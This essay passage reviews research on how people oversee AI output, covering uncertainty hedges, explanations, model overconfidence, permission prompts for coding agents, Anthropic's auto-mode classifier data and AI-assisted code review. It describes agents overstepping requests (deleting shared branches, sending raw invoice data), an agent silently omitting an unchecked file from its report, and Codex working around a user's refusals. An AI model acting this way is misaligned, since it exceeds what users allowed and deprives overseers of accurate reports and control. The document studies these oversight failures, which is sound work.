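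In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedging on 404 people. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". For another, the hedge was impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but".

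First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised people's accuracy from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. The researchers attached the hedges at random to right and wrong answers, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was correct. The hedges seem to have worked by making people check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported using their own internet search on 34% of the hedged questions and 23% of the others. In an exploratory breakdown, a hedge raised their accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right.

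In the same experiment, people who saw unhedged answers did much less checking. Only 19% of them reported relying on an internet search, compared with 93% of people who had no AI. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without it scored 65% and people with it scored 33%. Even with hedges, people who had this AI did no better overall than people who had none. Hedging also has a commercial drawback, since the first-person group was less willing to use the system again.

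Random hedges would be a nuisance with a model that is rarely wrong, so a useful display of doubt has to come from the model's own estimates of its uncertainty. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested such displays in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, with 192 people and a similar set of medical questions. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no display of uncertainty.

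None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. The highlighted words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. When people saw the step-by-step scores, they clicked on the sources for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% when they saw no scores, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores to judge the answer instead of checking it elsewhere. If so, the scores replaced the checking they were meant to encourage. The scores may also have been poor, since models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The highlights are also a weak guide to accuracy because the probability of a word isn't the probability that the claim is true. A word in a true sentence may have a low probability only because a synonym would fit equally well, while a false sentence may consist entirely of high-probability words.

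The second part of the study by Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, with short ones of 24 to 34 words and with bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Readers trusted the short explanations more than the bare statements, and the long ones most. But the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the same scale as before, where guessing scores 50%, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference small enough to be noise.

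### When reasons and sources help

In 2025, Kim and colleagues tested whether an explanation gives readers more to check, as it ought to. They gave 308 people eight hard general-knowledge questions with answers from a fictional assistant, half of them wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a similar test with DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The participants, high-school graduates, judged answers to Indian engineering entrance exam problems that most of them couldn't solve. Some saw the model's full reasoning, called a trace, or a summary of it. Others saw an explanation written after the answer, which either argued for it or gave arguments for and against it.

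| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **General-knowledge questions (2025)** | | |
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |
| **Exam problems (2026)** | | |
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
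| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The figures for wrong answers in the general-knowledge test are high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible than the right one.

In both tests, an explanation supporting the answer made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. In the general-knowledge test, people also said whether they would ask the assistant a follow-up question. When the answer was wrong, an explanation cut the share who would from 65% to 28%. This makes human checking less effective, because asking a follow-up question is one of the easier ways to expose a weak answer.

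Explanations may still do more good than harm. Among answers that already had sources, adding an explanation led people to accept 6.5 percentage points more of the right answers and 8.7 points more of the wrong ones. Suppose those rates held for a model that is wrong 5% of the time. For every 100 answers, people would accept about 6.2 more right answers and 0.44 more wrong ones. The explanations would be worth having unless accepting a wrong answer did more than about 14 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. An error in a meeting summary wouldn't be that harmful, but an error in a command that deletes data easily could be.

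Sources were the only addition in the general-knowledge test that made people accept fewer wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the assistant was wrong, people were right 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% if they didn't. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more. People who opened a source still accepted most of the wrong answers, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. Models in ordinary use also invent citations, a problem that has become notorious in legal filings.

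Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. For example, the assistant said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradiction like this, compared with 83% of those with a consistent explanation. An explanation can therefore help expose an error if it contains something the reader can check immediately.

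An incident diagnosis that includes the name of a log file and the time of an error likewise gives the engineer something to check. If the diagnosis is only that the symptoms are "consistent with memory pressure", it sounds just as expert, but the engineer has nothing specific to check. Like extra length, detail that nobody can check in the time available probably raises readers' confidence without improving their judgment.

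Palod and colleagues describe reasoning traces as persuasive but not informative, though their results are slightly more favorable. Showing the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones, so it helped readers somewhat but wouldn't have helped a reviewer catch more errors. Showing arguments for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. The researchers call this the only format that helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but the summary of the trace also did both, by smaller margins. With 25 people in each group and four wrong answers each, even the largest drop in acceptance of wrong answers could be chance, so the idea deserves a larger test.

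Other recent experiments give little reason to expect better-written explanations to solve the problem. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer related questions. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 61% to 63%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation greatly affected how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy.

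People's preferences are also a poor guide to what helps them. In the exam-problem test, readers said in 83% of cases that the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, a higher share than for any other format. But they also accepted the most wrong answers with this format, and a different model had written the explanation after the answer had been given.

### Why models sound surer than they should

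Those preferences matter because they influence training. After a language model has learned to imitate text, developers usually adjust it with rewards. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. If these people resemble the readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, they are only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they trust long and confident answers more. Training on their choices would then teach the model length and confidence more reliably than accuracy.

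Each step in this reasoning has some support. Kim and colleagues (2025) attribute models' habit of explaining everything to people's preference for long answers. Okumura's *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people tend to favour responses that match their expectations over more accurate ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a finding by Xie and colleagues that models trained only to imitate examples tend to have well-calibrated confidence, while training with rewards makes them overconfident.

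Automatic scoring can have this effect too, without a human grader. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so guessing gives a higher average score however small the chance of being right. If developers train models on such scores, or use them to choose which version to release, they will favour models that guess.

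A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs *k* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess is worth *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). That is more than zero only when

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if the penalty is three points, only when it is more than 75% sure. Operations work is closer to the test with the larger penalty, because a wrong command usually does far more harm than a model's admission that it can't tell. The same is true of alert triage, where a definite verdict can close an alert for good.

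Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that newer models were still overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates. Overconfidence on hard tasks is a problem for reviewers because that is where they most need a warning.

Asking the model how sure it is may not help much. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six leading models on a single unusual task, judging the age of an author. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. The confidence number depended mainly on which model the researchers asked. One narrow task can't show that stated confidence is useless everywhere, but the result gives teams a good reason to test it on their own questions before relying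 on it.

A model asked to rate an answer it has just given may also be overconfident because the answer is its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented answers to exam questions either as the model's own or as the user's. Every model tested was more confident in answers presented as its own, and its calibration was worse for them. If the models had mainly been flattering the user, they would have been more confident in the user's answers. An engineer who types "are you sure?" under a diagnosis is asking the model to rate its own answer, which is the condition where calibration was worse.

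### Inconsistent answers and missing facts

Reviewers also judge an answer by its author's record. A colleague who has just read one graph correctly will almost certainly read a similar one correctly too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that this inference is less safe with models. The November 2026 test has 544 prompts in groups of four, each made up of an easy question and three close variants, with changes such as different names or a different layout. The best five of 18 models got between 96% and 98% of the prompts right on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when a group counted as correct only if the model answered all four versions correctly four times each.

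If a model had an independent 97% chance of success on each try, it would get sixteen right answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because some prompts caused repeated failures and most caused none. Running the same prompt again is therefore a weaker check than it seems, since a model that was wrong once is more likely than usual to be wrong again.

Kelly and colleagues built the test from prompts that at least one model had already failed, and people working without tools got only 91% of the original questions right, so the 86% doesn't estimate reliability in ordinary work. But because models are inconsistent on easy questions, a reviewer who reads less carefully when a question looks easy can still miss errors. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which should concern any team that pastes dashboard screenshots into a model.

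A model can also mislead without making a false statement. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to check ten configuration files, and one of them won't open. If the agent reports that all ten are fine, the engineer may catch the false claim by opening some of the files. If it lists the nine files it checked and reports no errors in them, every sentence is true, and there is no claim about the tenth file to verify. The engineer needs a separate list of what the report should have covered to notice the gap. Without one, finding an omission can mean redoing much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

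In the prescribing experiment, students missed most of the dangerous drugs that the software hadn't flagged. An omission from a written report may be even harder to catch, because the reader may never see the evidence that the report left out.

Summaries can also omit caveats. Mator and colleagues give an invented example in which a summary describes a "widespread intrusion campaign" against US energy infrastructure, but the source documents mention unauthorised access at only two regional utilities. The summary omits the detail that would have shown a SOC analyst how limited the evidence was.

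Okumura measured how often models leave out such caveats. He gave four leading models from 2026 six business scenarios in which two things occurred together, but the evidence couldn't show that one caused the other. The models pointed this out in 92% to 100% of their responses when asked for an academic assessment, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for practical advice. Of the responses to practical prompts that asked for a recommendation or a justification, one in 200 was suitably cautious.

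Incident diagnosis often starts from this kind of evidence, such as errors that began at 14:05 after someone released new code at 14:00. An engineer under pressure asks what to do, which is the form of question that got the fewest caveats. When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider from the perspective of cause and effect, 71% to 100% of the responses that had lacked the caveat included it. The models could evidently supply the caveat, but the follow-up helps only an engineer who already suspects that one is missing.

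## Approving an agent's commands one prompt at a time

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files, install software and run programs on a developer's computer. Before many of these actions, the agent stops and shows a permission prompt asking the developer to allow or refuse that one action. An approved command runs immediately, so the developer has less time to reconsider than with a wrong diagnosis, which does no harm until somebody acts on it.

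### What a prompt shows

A language model can only write out a command. The program around it, called the harness, checks the command against a set of rules, then runs it, refuses it or asks the developer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an approval prompt from Codex. The user had asked for a one-word change in a file called "foo". Codex asked to run a dense snippet of shell code that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, replaced the word, and then searched the file for the old and new words.

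If the developer says yes, the code runs with the developer's access rights, the harness passes the result back to the model, and the model writes its next command. A session can repeat this loop hundreds of times. Codex also offered the option "Yes, and don't ask again" for `sed -i`, the command that made the replacement. But `sed -i` can change any text file, so a developer who picks this option to save time on "foo" has probably also approved later edits to other files.

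According to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an approver has to work out what security-relevant effects a command will have on the current workspace, and whether the user's request covers them. The command's text may not show these effects. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it executes whatever is in that script. `cargo build` compiles a program, but it can also run scripts from the packages the program uses, and a malicious script could read the developer's private login key. Even an expert who knows what both commands normally do could approve a harmful run of either.

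Even when a command's effects are obvious, they may go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project), and the agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Any developer can see that the command deletes branches, but it is harder to notice that the request was vague and that the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

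Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of the approval prompt matters in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv. The recipient is right and the file name is harmless, but the agent had filled the file with raw invoice data. In the study, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts.

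| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Only 20 people used each prompt, and the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which also took them longer to read. Commercial agents give their users little of this information. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line.

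An auditor would call that a design deficiency, but a better prompt would take more of the developer's time. Anthropic says that prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 39 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 65 minutes, compared with about 27 minutes at 16 seconds each.

Zhong and colleagues also analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them, and in 80 the user had switched on automatic approval. People rarely post about sessions in which nothing goes wrong, so these counts don't measure how often prompts fail. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved a loss that the user couldn't fully undo.

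### Habituation to warnings

Habituation is the decline in attention to a repeated prompt or warning. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings and found that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, found that the pattern held across a five-day working week.

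A weaker brain response needn't mean a worse decision, since people may simply recognise a familiar warning faster. Behavioural evidence is more useful here. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in which users heeded permission warnings substantially less over three weeks. The decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

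This last result helps separate learning from inattention as explanations for the decline. A developer who has approved 50 safe commands may check the next one less carefully because experience suggests it will be safe too, which is reasonable under the cost-benefit rule for checking. But changing the warning's appearance helped, even though a new colour or layout gives no information about how dangerous a request is, so some of the decline must have been due to inattention.

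People do heed some warnings, though. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. These warnings appear when there is a specific reason to distrust a website. But a permission prompt often appears only because that type of command needs approval, and usually nothing is wrong.

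### Anthropic's approval data

Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) explains why the company was replacing most permission prompts with a classifier, an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic's earlier post gave an approval rate for prompts of 93%, and neither post explains the difference.

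Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. 62% had at some point bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant requests.

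Anthropic also ran an experiment to measure the catch rate. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a test environment. They knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing harmful, because only the text had changed.

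Of the 1,053 commands, the testers caught 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The rest of this table follows from Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%. If they had behaved the same way with the classifier running, adding them as a second check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

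Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands that appeared late in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, which would explain some of the drop. Anthropic doesn't give the size of either group or say how it chose when to make the swap.

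### What the data can support

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence that users approve commands by reflex. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A developer who catches all 10 and refuses 20 safe commands for other reasons has the same 97% approval rate as one who misses all 10 and refuses 30 safe ones. When dangerous commands are this rare, you can tell almost nothing from the approval rate about whether anyone is catching them. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the high rate to suggest that many users approve by reflex, which may well be true but can't be inferred from the rate.

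The 39% rejection rate for plans also doesn't show that people read plans more carefully, because a plan covers many decisions and a developer can reject it over any one of them. If a plan contained 16 independent decisions, and the developer objected to each with the same 3% probability as a single command, the developer would reject 39% of plans without taking any extra care. Developers may also reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach. The rate does show that they are willing to reject what Claude proposes.

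The experiment is better evidence because Anthropic knew which commands were dangerous. But the testers had little to lose in a study environment, so a developer working on a real company database might be more careful. Some testers may not have known enough about shell commands to recognise the danger, and readers can't judge the commands for themselves because the post doesn't include them. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated have a reason to pay attention.

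Two smaller studies found much higher catch rates. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests even with the most basic prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. Most of them allowed one arguable case, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that case, the figure would be about 68%.

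Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, which must have helped. Bad requests were also common, making up half of the requests in one study and 7 out of 18 in the other. People who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one planted command among what could be dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to a developer's normal day. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how well people judge agents' actions in general, but it is more relevant to long sessions in which almost everything is safe.

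Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results, because it was defending a change that lets its product run longer without interruption. It also chose which figures to release. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, it reports serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the sessions, so this comparison adds little to the experiment.

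The experiment counted only missed dangers, not safe commands wrongly blocked. Anthropic's earlier post reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The same post describes the classifier as "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action with care. The August post still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

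Prompts are probably a weak safeguard when a developer sees many of them and nearly all are harmless. Even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, about 59% would still get through. The classifier was clearly better than the testers at blocking this set of commands, but we can't conclude from the data that it is better than an engineer who knows the system and has time to check one important change. For the many users who have allowed all Python commands, the catch rate hardly matters, because they no longer see a prompt for some of the most powerful commands.

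### How developers describe their own approvals

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

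About 77% of the respondents look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected ones. This is sensible, but it works only when the danger is visible. Almost all (98%) are more willing to grant read-only access, although reading can also do permanent harm, because a developer can't undo a leak by restoring a backup. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks involved leaked secrets.

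In the interviews, one practitioner with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure, so a tool shouldn't treat them as proof of what the user will want in the future.

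Refusing an agent's request blocks one command, but the developer may also have to rule out the whole approach. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task another way. The interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals.

Developers who carefully check an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful than other developers when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

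The 61% also sounds worse than it is, because it includes anyone who often approved even one of the survey's seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share of all respondents who often did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Wu and colleagues point out that approving without close review can be reasonable for familiar, low-risk actions.

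Of the surveyed developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey doesn't show why, and the answers are self-reports from volunteers, but the results give teams little reason to expect that stories about past accidents will fix their approval habits.

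Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines of code have changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of sensitive action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. But a diff of the project won't show that an agent deleted a file elsewhere on the computer or sent a password to an outside server, and only 20% of the respondents logged or audited their agents' actions. In the same survey, 57% said they watched the agent while it worked. The 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely did so, and when they looked at the logs, they mostly just glanced at them.

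## Reviewing and approving code

A colleague usually receives an agent's finished edits as a pull request. Reviewing a pull request is easier than responding to permission prompts, because nothing takes effect until someone merges the change, the review can take an hour if needed, and the reviewer can read all the new code. But a model may also have written much of the text accompanying the code, and that text can influence the review.

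### Where model text reaches the reviewer

Suppose a program unpacks zip files that users upload and should write the contents only to the folder `/srv/upload`, but an attacker can choose file names that make it write elsewhere. A developer asks an agent to fix this. The agent adds a line that rejects any path that doesn't begin with `/srv/upload`, along with a comment explaining the line and a few tests. It then submits a pull request with a description of the change. The automated tests pass, and a review tool built on another language model posts a list of possible problems. A colleague reads some or all of this and approves the change, which is then merged into the main branch.

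The fix doesn't work. If there is a neighbouring folder called `/srv/upload-keys`, an attacker can still write files there, because its path also begins with `/srv/upload`. The description makes this easy to miss, since a reviewer who has just read that the change keeps files inside the upload folder may see the folder check and not ask which paths would pass it.

Human authors write misleading descriptions too, but a reviewer can ask them what they intended. An agent's code, comments, tests and description all come from the same model, so they will probably be consistent even if the model misinterpreted the problem, and the tests won't cover cases it missed.

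Many developers complain that polished code gets an easier review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to sort through a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and built a theory of how AI is changing review. Part of the theory is that clean, idiomatic code makes reviewers read less deeply and so find fewer bugs. One practitioner wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Others said they had become suspicious of AI-written code and read every line, which is slower but catches more bugs. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a theory for others to test. Their sources are what people chose to write in public, some of them with a product to sell, so they show that the worry is common but not how often polish leads reviewers to miss bugs.

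The review tool's list steers the reviewer in another way, by pointing to particular lines. Researchers have tested this with professional developers.

### What a ready-made list of problems does

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 developers, all but one of them professionals, to review programs of up to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, across 12 programs. Developers did some reviews from scratch. For others, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, edit or delete its comments. For a third group, they started from a list of exactly the planted problems, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as automatically generated to simulate a perfect tool.

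| | From scratch | With ChatGPT's review | With the complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems on the list supplied (average) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually all |
| Different lines commented on, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Median time | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
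| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers kept an average of 89% of the problems ChatGPT listed. Pooling all the lists gives about 81%, presumably because reviewers deleted more from the long ones. Keeping them doesn't in itself show overreliance, because a reviewer should keep a valid comment, and the researchers didn't include false ones to test whether anyone would reject them. More worryingly, reviews written with ChatGPT's help were longer but contained no more of the problems planted in the code, which two outside developers rated as more serious than the other problems in the reviews.

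The extra length came mostly from minor points. In one program, ChatGPT suggested adding comments to a method that was already fairly clear, but missed that a function converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

Tufano and colleagues think the list biased the reviewers. This is a form of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point that someone else has supplied, in this case a set of places in the code. The reviewer checks whether the comment at each place is right, which feels like a review even though the rest of the code has had much less attention.

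A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. ChatGPT's lists included 42% of the planted problems on average, and reviewers working alone found about half. If the reviewers had searched just as hard with a list in front of them, and if the problems they found had been unrelated to the ones ChatGPT found, the two together would have caught

1 − (0.58 × 0.5) = 71%.

They caught 50%. But a more innocent explanation is that ChatGPT found the easy problems. If people would have found most of those anyway, the list would add little no matter how hard anyone searched.

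The line counts are better evidence of anchoring. The 24 reviews done from scratch commented on 484 different lines in total, while the 24 that began with ChatGPT's list commented on only 371. Each reviewer with a list covered about as much code as one without, but reviewers with a list covered more of the same code as each other. When a team asks two people to review an important change, the second is less likely to catch what the first missed if both start from the same list.

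Pointing reviewers to specific places in the code can also help. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code with or without another reviewer's comments. The comments helped people find certain types of bug they would otherwise have missed. A list of issues can therefore improve the search near the places it names and weaken it elsewhere, so whether it helps overall depends on how much it leaves out.

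The lists didn't save time either. Reviews took longer with both lists, even the perfect one, because reviewers had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The differences weren't statistically significant, and with 24 reviews of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a modest saving. Some of the developers may also have been new to such tools. People who use one every day would probably get faster, but that could be because they check less.

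### What review tools catch now

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested tools much newer than the GPT-4 model used in that experiment, and did so on real bugs. In a "lights-off" factory, AI both writes and reviews the code, with little or no human supervision. The researchers collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects and traced each to the pull request that contained it. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging and missed the other half, which were discovered later. Each review agent then examined the original pull requests without being told that they contained bugs.

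The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, listed the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7% of cases. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure is impressive because those bugs had all passed whatever review the project gave them.

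These rates measure only how often agents caught the known bug. Opus 5 reported about six findings per review, usually with at most one matching the known bug, and the benchmark doesn't record whether the others were right. A human reviewer would have to check them all. However, Yang and colleagues found that agents rank their findings well, with 89% of catches in the top three.

The agents were more likely to miss bugs in large changes, in changes that mixed several kinds of file, and in pull requests that were themselves bug fixes. With bug fixes, they may have concentrated on whether the fix worked and overlooked what else it broke. The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required reading other files, knowing the project, or running the program. On 800 further tasks from two very large private codebases at one company,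 performance fell by up to 25.5%. In those codebases, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, but this difference accounted for only a fifth of the gap in performance.

Agents rarely had trouble finding the right file. Across six leading models, they opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In about a quarter of runs, then, the agent commented on the right file but misdiagnosed the bug or raised a different issue. A human reviewer looking into such a comment might spot the real bug, but might equally deal with the comment and move on, satisfied that the file had been checked.

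Misleading text can also fool the review agent. In a pull request for Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition didn't do it, but every model endorsed it. In another case, Opus 5 treated a faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. As with the upload folder, the description misled the person, but here it misled the tool as well. If both have read the same description, the tool's approval adds less reassurance than it seems to.

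Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure is the average of 100%, for the bugs that human reviewers originally caught, and 64.2%, the agent's score on the rest. No one reviewed code with the agent's help to produce it. The calculation assumes that reviewers with the agent's list would still find everything they had found without it, which the experiment with 29 developers gives reason to doubt. If reviewers had looked only where the agent pointed, the total would have been the agent's own 71.9%. People therefore add about ten points in this estimate, and anchoring could remove some or all of that gain.

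This contribution will probably get harder to make. As tools catch more of the bugs that are visible in the changed lines, a larger share of the remaining bugs will be ones that reviewers can find only if they know the rest of the system. Tufano and colleagues suggest that reviewers finish their own review before seeing the tool's, which would give them a reason to look further.

### Whether people trust code more because a model wrote it

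Before agents submitted whole pull requests, researchers worried about programmers who accepted an assistant's suggestions as they worked. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant, based on an early OpenAI model, wrote less secure code than those without an assistant, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. People who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts wrote code with fewer flaws.

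*Lost at C*, also from 2023, reported less alarming results. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a program in C, where memory errors are common and dangerous. Students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without one. The two experiments used different tasks and languages, and their models are long out of date, so neither gives a useful estimate of how secure AI-assisted code is today. The finding about confidence may still hold, since Shaw and Nave also found that access to a chatbot made people more confident, even though the chatbot was often wrong. But the developers who reviewed code with ChatGPT's help were not significantly more confident than those who worked from scratch.

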